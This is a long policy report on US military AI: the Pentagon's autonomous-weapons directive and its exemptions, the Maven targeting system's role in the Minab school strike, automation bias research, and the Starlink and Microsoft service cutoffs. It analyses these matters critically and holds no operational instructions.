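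Only department officials conduct the two reviews. The first mostly covers the design and plans. Officials check that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The second requires demonstrations, a full legal review, a way of monitoring the weapon in use, and proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

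Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect a base, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, from sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for example jamming

In the last three cases, the weapon may select only equipment as a target, not people. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary purchasing approval, and a commander may not use one outside its exemption without going to the three officials.

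Any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The requirements on testing and human judgment still apply under a waiver, but no senior reviewer has to verify that the weapon meets them. Congress has taken some interest in these waivers, and the Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

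The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense. This could mean that nobody had proposed the kind of weapon the review was meant for, or that the exemptions and definitions let developers design weapons to avoid it.

### A gun, a drone and a list

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that the Pentagon's definitions are too imprecise because one weapon can fit several of them. Its example is C-RAM, a gun armies use to shoot down rockets and mortar shells before they reach a base. In automatic mode, the gun finds a shell and fires without anyone choosing the target, so it is autonomous. If a soldier watches and can stop it, it is also operator-supervised and exempt from senior review. In a mode where the soldier picks each target, it would be semi-autonomous.

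The overlap does little harm for the gun itself, because the directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous but exempts this defensive use. The category would matter if soldiers left the gun in automatic mode to fire at people climbing the fence, because no exemption covers that. The example also shows how ordinary some autonomous weapons are. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the common definition includes equipment that armed forces have used for decades.

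A drone that circles over a valley for an hour and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a type of target and left the drone to find the individual tanks. No exemption applies, so it needs both senior reviews. A similar drone that waits overhead for the right moment to hit a target that a person has already picked is not autonomous, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains.

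Nobody could tell these two drones apart by looking at them. Tan cites Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive described an arrangement in which the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. Changing the settings or orders could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders from making that change without approval, but an outsider would have to see the orders to know whether they had complied.

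The third example is a language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts a list of forty buildings to strike. Officers approve the list and aircrews carry out the attacks. A model on an office computer does not appear to be a weapon system, so the directive would not apply to it at all.

A lawyer could dispute that, because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's military dictionary, where the term covers weapons and the related equipment they need. Targeting software might count as related equipment. If it did, the model would have to meet the directive's testing requirements, but no under secretary would have to review it. This is because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review.

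Either way, whether the arrangement counts as autonomous depends almost entirely on the officers' approval, and the directive sets no minimum time for it. It would treat an officer who approves forty buildings in six minutes as having selected them. The whole arrangement would clearly be autonomous only if the software passed its list straight to armed drones, which then attacked without further approval.

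This example is the closest to how armed forces use frontier models. They already use AI-assisted target lists in war through the Maven system. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have a frontier model inside any autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Would better definitions help?

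In a July 2026 article, Tan argues that the directive's categories are broadly sound but that the Pentagon should clarify how they apply. One problem is how tightly an operator must define a target group. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, they may no longer be attacking the group the commander selected. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

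The other problem is software that acts as well as analyses. Scale AI, the contractor behind Defense Llama, describes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Tan finds no clear place for such systems in the directive. Tan also thinks autonomy may come to lie in the network that connects many weapons, which fits poorly with a policy that covers weapon systems individually.

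Human Rights Watch is much more critical of the directive and considers it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, on a review the clinic did with Human Rights Watch, warns that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. On this view, clearer categories would mainly help developers work out which approvals they need.

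Tan's example of scattered tanks is still a good reason to fix the wording, since two commanders could read the present text differently in good faith. But the definitions only determine which weapons senior officials must examine. They do not limit what those officials may approve, which is the main thing critics want to change.

### Judgment or control

The usual alternative is "meaningful human control", which 42 states endorsed in a joint statement in September 2025. This phrase has no agreed definition either. Human Rights Watch supports a treaty that would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

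| Use | Under the directive | Under a treaty of the kind Human Rights Watch wants |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that fires at incoming shells | Allowed without senior review | Probably allowed, with rules to keep people in control |
| Drone that searches a valley for a model of tank | Allowed if it passes both reviews | Depends on how much control people keep over the area, the time and the attack |
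| Drone that searches a valley for enemy soldiers | Allowed if it passes both reviews | Banned |
| Language model that drafts a target list | Probably outside the directive, or exempt from senior review | Probably outside a treaty that covers only autonomous weapons |

The two standards overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest, because the directive also requires limits on time and area and a way to switch functions off. They differ most when an enemy jams the radio link. Jamming has disrupted remotely piloted drones in Ukraine, and this vulnerability is a large part of the military case for autonomy. If meaningful control means that someone must be able to call off an attack until the last moment, it would forbid autonomous drones where armies most want them. An American commander could answer that they exercised judgment before launch. That answer is fairly convincing for a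 two-minute flight over a tank column in open desert, but much less so for an hour's search near a town, because the commander does not know who has driven into the area since launch.

The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2023 the Harvard Human Rights Clinic wrote that Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and Britain had, like the United States, consistently resisted calls to negotiate a treaty. But countries that resist a treaty do not necessarily accept the American standard. China's UN ambassador said in September 2026 that humans must always have the final power to decide, which, taken literally, is stricter than the Pentagon's directive.

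### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding agreement.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the UN talks broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. According to the summary, more than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call to negotiate it within a year. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to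 the United States as well as Russia.

The conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Any party can block a consensus, so Russia or the United States could again stop a binding text then. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in the 1990s, but it would bind only those that joined. For now, the limits on American autonomous weapons are the existing law of war and the Pentagon's own directive.

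### An overdue update and a new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The 2023 text therefore appears to be still in force, although the Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the result.

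Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, said in June that an update made sense given how fast the technology was moving, but that everything depended on its content, which was unknown (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). The memorandum gives few clues. It stresses the chain of command and commanders' accountability but never uses the phrase "human judgment".

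The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons. Williams's *Under new management* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems in July. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the kind of headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber. Its "service-like authorities" would let it do some of what the Army, Navy and Air Force do for themselves. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops and engineers can adapt drones quickly, as Ukraine has done.

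An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to discuss the powers it wants with Congress by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Vincent obtained it for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

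None of these announcements identifies who would approve the command's weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the same senior officials who approve everyone else's weapons would approve them. Combatant commanders use autonomous weapons but do not approve them, and even Special Operations Command, which develops some of its own equipment, has to submit its autonomous weapons for review. A new command with similar powers would presumably have to do the same.

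That fits badly with Hegseth's plan for rapid adaptation, because a drone unit that changes its targeting software every few weeks could keep triggering new reviews. The Pentagon could speed up the reviews or let the command approve its own changes. Under the second option, one four-star officer would be in charge of the people who develop a weapon, those who use it and those who judge whether it leaves enough room for human judgment.

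## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon's directive barely covers software that proposes targets and leaves the decision to people. US forces relied on the main American software of this kind, the Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a missile strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. US commanders maintain that people make the final decision on every target, so the strike raises the question of what that decision involves.

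### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its troops, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested against work on military AI. Palantir took over as the main company soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

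Maven's image-recognition software finds objects in pictures and video. The Maven Smart System is a larger platform that combines those findings with other intelligence on one map, which staff can use to plan strikes. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers and engineers revised the system in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 companies taking part. When soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it. This gave the corps some practical control over the system, but that control depended on soldiers noticing the problem.

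In these exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people split that work equally and each decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven has since spread to every US military service and to NATO allies. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS later put the number at roughly 80,000, relying on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own long-term place in the budget.

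CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Most of its evidence is about speed and staffing, from which readers can learn little about mistakes. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts from the corps did so 84% of the time. The software has improved a lot since then, but the public has no comparable figures for the version that US forces used in Iran.

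### How a target passes through Maven

Public demonstrations and the Scarlet Dragon exercises show roughly this sequence:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and other sources send in data. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources through Maven in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the data and draw a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen.
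3. An analyst checks whether the model has labelled the object correctly.
4. Staff confirm what and where the object is, discard anything they may not lawfully attack, and rank the rest.
5. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them by, for example, distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The request goes up the chain of command to an officer who can approve or reject it.
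7. A user sends the order, watches the result through the same sensors and stores an assessment of the damage.

Headquarters staff may combine some of these steps when they are in a hurry. Before Maven, staff had to move each target by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

An analyst can usually tell whether a yellow box marks a tank or a bus. Buildings are harder to identify because a classroom's roof may look just like a barracks roof. To tell them apart, staff need records of who uses the building, and those records can be years old. The officer who approves the strike may see only a summary of the records.

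Language models were added to the system later. Through Palantir's software, Claude can answer an analyst's questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from image recognition.

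### What happened in Minab

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before Maven.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, shows that a wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. Satellite images, videos and posts collected by The New York Times (2026) indicate that a precision strike hit the school around the time of the attacks on the base.

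Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media said the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most later press accounts put the number of children killed at 120 or slightly more.

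Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike, but a US military investigation preliminarily found that the United States had carried it out, two officials told The Intercept for its *Pentagon Report* (2026). As of September, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### What officials have told reporters

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from reporters' anonymous sources, whose emphasis has changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that a common human error was a more likely cause than new technology, which they considered unlikely. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

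Later reports described why the error went uncorrected. An intelligence analyst had written a note about changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that others had missed the note and that the military's systems did not exchange information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. In July, three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Those warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

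AI became prominent in these accounts in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarises the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, over-reliance on AI and staff cuts, which had fallen heavily on the office responsible for protecting civilians. The headline goes further than this summary, in which AI is one of several causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

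The March and September accounts can both be true. Someone failed to update an old record, the software turned the record into a proposed target, and the people who approved the target did not check it again. But if CNN's sources are right, officials trusted the software's proposed target while ignoring its warnings that their information was old. Pressure to move quickly explains this better than blind faith in machines does.

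American forces have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI creates more chances to repeat the mistake by allowing forces to strike more targets. If one target record in 500 has a fatal error that nobody catches, a headquarters that strikes 100 targets a day will make one such mistake about every five days, and one that strikes 1,000 will make about two a day.

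### What Palantir and Anthropic answer

Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company may be right in a narrow sense, because software that accurately displays an out-of-date record is working as designed. But a buyer could reasonably have asked for software that blocks approval of a target until someone has dealt with the warning about the record's age.

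According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he did not know, because the California court found that Anthropic cannot see what users type into Claude on closed Pentagon networks.

Press accounts of Claude's work differ too. The Decoder wrote that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe a system in which Claude reads thousands of reports and highlights some places for a closer look. It is still unknown whether Claude processed anything about the Minab site.

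### Findings that the Pentagon has not published

In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about the strike, and the House members asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. KEYT reported that an official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which needed more examination.

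The Associated Press (2026) found in early July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes, and Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had not released it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because Iran could learn from a full report how American forces find targets. But the Pentagon could disclose how many people reviewed the first day's targets, or whether the officer who approved the Minab target saw the warnings, without revealing much about those methods.

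### How long a reviewer might have had

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If several teams work in parallel, each has more time per target. The figures in the table are for teams that share the targets equally and work for 24 hours without a break.

| Review teams | Time for each target | What a reviewer could probably check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | The label and location on the screen |
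| 10 | About 14 minutes | The date of the images, a list of protected sites, and the school's website if the computer allows a web search |
| 50 | About 72 minutes | Old and new satellite images side by side, and earlier analysts' notes |
| 84 | About 2 hours | All of these, plus a call to whoever wrote the record |

The last row can be compared with the 18th Airborne Corps's pace in an exercise. The corps reported that it could complete its review process for sensitive targets within two hours, according to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. At two hours per target, 84 teams would have needed the whole day to review a thousand targets.

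The wall in Minab had been visible in satellite images for about a decade, so even 14 minutes might have been enough for someone who had a reason to doubt the record to check it. Someone with only 86 seconds would have had to rely on the information on the screen.

These figures could mislead, because forces that strike 1,000 targets in a day do not necessarily choose them that day. The United States and Israel started this war, so planners could have prepared many of the first targets weeks or months earlier. Ten teams working around the clock for 30 days would have had more than seven hours for each of the thousand reviews. In that case, a shortage of time would not explain the error, and ignoring the warnings would be much harder to excuse.

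Preparation helps less as a war goes on. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reported in mid-April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. That averages nearly 300 a day over the first six weeks or so of the war, and staff must have found some of those targets during the fighting.

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed proposed targets, when they reviewed them or how many they rejected. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were too rushed to do their job.

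### Why people accept a machine's advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may not use it, because of automation bias. People show this bias when they act on a machine's wrong recommendation or miss a danger because the machine did not flag it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, and after a first answer they could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

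If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could do harm by moving them from mild suspicion to misplaced trust. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, in no danger and under no pressure from a commander. The AI of that time was also far less capable and less familiar than today's.

In a later experiment, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI. Half received sound advice throughout, and for the others the researchers planted errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The course did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice, but the study had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

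No experiment of this kind closely reproduces the conditions in a wartime headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the usual tests of AI models reveal little about hierarchical settings where people work under pressure and with little time. The tests do not adequately measure over-reliance, anchoring (sticking too closely to the first answer one sees) or the gradual loss of skills among operators. It adds that developers tune many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference. A model that passes every accuracy test could therefore still make the people using it worse at spotting its remaining errors.

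### What makes an approval a decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on whether to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. Neither statement shows whether the person who approved the strike had any real chance of discovering the school.

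On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic.

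Critics mention time and information most often as conditions for human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress in June to require that people have enough of both to exercise genuine judgment. The information also has to come from a source other than the system that proposed the target. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but that failures could still happen with humans in the loop.

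A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify such targets with a non-AI source for five years. Checking a recent photograph or the school's website would have exposed the mistake. But checking Maven's proposal against the old intelligence record, which was presumably compiled by people, would have satisfied the rule and confirmed the wrong target. In this case, requiring recent evidence would have helped more than requiring non-AI evidence.

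Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This could work well, because software can compare old and new images of every site on a list, a task that would tire human reviewers. But it could also give reviewers another reason to assume that someone else has checked. The reported warnings in Minab were already automatic, so better detection will not help much if officers remain free to ignore the warnings.

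The law requires more than an officer's signature. *Iran* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under the test Sari and Evans describe, an officer who knew the record was old and could have checked it would have had poor grounds for relying on it. If the warning never reached the officer, most of the fault may lie with the people who saw it or with those who designed the process. That is another reason to record who saw each warning and what they did about it.

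A reviewer must also be free to refuse. Someone who has to explain every rejection to an impatient superior, but never an approval, will probably approve too often. One remedy is to require a written reason for overriding a warning. Staff might paste in the same sentence each time on a busy day, but an inspector could at least see the repetition.

The share of targets that reviewers approve is a poor measure of how carefully they work. If 98% of the proposals are sound, a careful reviewer will approve about 98% of them, only slightly fewer than a careless one. Airport security services use a better measure: they insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans and count how many the staff catch. Armed forces could do the same in exercises by adding schools and clinics with outdated records to the target list. They could then vary the time allowed for each review and see how the catch rate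 changes, which would give commanders a tested limit on how many targets a team can handle in a day.

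## When suppliers withheld service: Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel

Staff can review a target only while their software and communications work. Two American companies have withheld services that foreign armed forces relied on. SpaceX withheld satellite internet from Ukraine's forces in 2022, and Microsoft withheld cloud services from Israel's in 2025. Neither case was mainly about a frontier model, but both companies ran the service on their own equipment, as many AI suppliers do with their models. A ministry that rents a model could therefore lose it in a similar way.

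### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

Starlink, a service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects small dishes on the ground to thousands of satellites in low orbit. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink dishes. Musk answered within ten hours that the service was active. Ukrainian troops came to use it to talk to their commanders, watch video from drones and aim artillery.

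Press accounts of what went wrong that September describe two different events, one in Crimea and one around Kherson. In Crimea, Ukraine planned a surprise attack on Russian warships with explosive sea drones. According to Snopes (2023), CNN reported a year later, based on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Fortune (2023) reported Musk's reply that coverage had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. In the corrected account, SpaceX declined to extend its service but did not cut off existing coverage.

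The Kherson case is more serious. A Reuters investigation, republished in Insurance Journal (2025), found that Musk ordered a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

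SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence that service failed is stronger than the evidence that Musk ordered it. People near the front confirm the failure, though one remembered an outage of several hours and another of several days. Only the three anonymous insiders connect it to an order from Musk.

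The insiders believed that Musk feared a Ukrainian advance could provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin had made a nuclear threat on 21 September, and some senior American officials shared the fear. But Reuters could not establish whether anyone in the US government discussed the outage with Musk afterwards. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could explain little. Soldiers at the front did not know whether the cause was a technical fault, Russian sabotage or a decision made in California.

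### The Pentagon becomes the customer

Musk was not under a US military contract when he refused the Crimea request, according to NZ Herald. When the story came out in September 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was asked what it meant for American forces. PBS's *Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea* reports that the refusal raised the question of whether future contracts should state more explicitly that the military may use its purchases in war. Kendall expected any company that signed a Pentagon contract to comply with it, SpaceNews reported.

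Congress was more concerned, and the Senate Armed Services Committee began looking into the refusal (Dennis and Tiron, *Elon Musk's Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*, 2023). Three of its Democratic members asked whether the Pentagon had authority to intervene when a satellite company restricts Ukraine's access (NBC News, *Shaheen, Warren and Duckworth want to know if Musk limited Ukraine's Starlink*, 2023).

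In mid-2023, the Pentagon agreed to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. The research firm Quilty Space values the agreement at $537 million, but its terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX may still restrict coverage during an attack. The contract presumably gives the US government more say over the service than it had in 2022. It also makes Ukraine's service depend partly on the US government.

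A contract does not stop a supplier from making threats. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon withdrew the threat, but Insurance Journal reports that NASA lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice of termination. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts at the time, so carrying out the threat would have put a lot of its own business at risk.

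The limits on what Ukraine may do with Starlink are also unclear. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent this. Some Ukrainian attack drones nevertheless carry Starlink antennas. Either SpaceX has relaxed its position or it tolerates a use it once tried to block.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

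On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency similar to the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Sources said a Dutch data centre held up to 8,000 terabytes of calls, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls itself.

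That May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that a review found no breach of its terms by the Israeli defence ministry. After The Guardian's report, it ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators studied Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers.

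Microsoft may also have known less than it should have. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were its reservists. Senior people at headquarters worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew. A supplier can't easily enforce a ban on a particular use if the employees closest to the customer don't report breaches, or if foreign secrecy rules restrict what they can pass on.

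Microsoft announced on 25 September 2025 that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the company would not explain how it would stop the military from moving its surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, confirms that the ministry remained a customer for software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

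Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft made its decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said the cut-off caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials had an obvious reason to say this, but the early transfer makes the claim fairly believable.

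The transfer may have missed some evidence, though. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes court filings from the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In one document, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original recordings of his calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. If the document is right, a measure aimed at mass surveillance also cut Israeli authorities off from evidence about the attack. The FBI has copies of six recordings, and by mid-October 2026 there was no reported ruling on whether the court would accept them.

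### Why the effects differed

| | SpaceX in Ukraine, 2022 | Microsoft in Israel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Fear of nuclear escalation | Breach of a ban on mass surveillance of civilians |
| Technical means | Refused to activate an area; reportedly switched off others | Disabled chosen subscriptions |
| Contractual right | Unclear; no US military contract covered the Crimea request | Standard terms of service that bound the ministry |
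| Notice | No sign of any before the Kherson outage | About a week before the announcement; the review had been public since mid-August |
| Effect | Hours or days without communications; reportedly a failed encirclement | Data moved elsewhere; officials reported no operational damage |

Advance warning explains much of the difference in effect between the two cases. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the first article and Microsoft's announcement, and recordings can be copied to another company's computers. A soldier whose satellite link fails during an attack has only minutes to respond and no substitute for the satellites.

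The two methods also differed in precision. Switching off service in an area affects everyone there who depends on the signal, including a medic calling for an ambulance. Disabling a subscription can be more precise, but only if the supplier knows what the customer stores there. The lost recordings in the al-Muhtadi case suggest that Microsoft may not have known, perhaps because the review never looked at the customer's files.

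### A private veto or a check on abuse

Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained in a 2025 debate that control of Starlink rests with Musk alone, "allowing his whims to dictate access to vital infrastructure." Musk's fear of nuclear war was not foolish, but weighing that risk against a Ukrainian advance is a government's job. He did not have to explain himself to Ukraine's parliament or to anyone else with soldiers at the front.

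Microsoft made similar choices in the weeks after the 7 October attack. It gave Israel emergency help to find hostages, beyond its normal contracts, and approved some requests but refused others. The company presents this as careful oversight, but an Israeli officer whose request it refused might well have said it gave Microsoft a veto over a rescue.

The case for letting companies refuse service is strongest when nobody else will stop an abuse. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and that watchdogs inside Israel's security services could not be relied on after the failures of 7 October. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had little hope of stopping it. A company with a published rule against mass surveillance could at least stop supplying the tools. The digital rights group EFF urged Google and Amazon to follow Microsoft's example.

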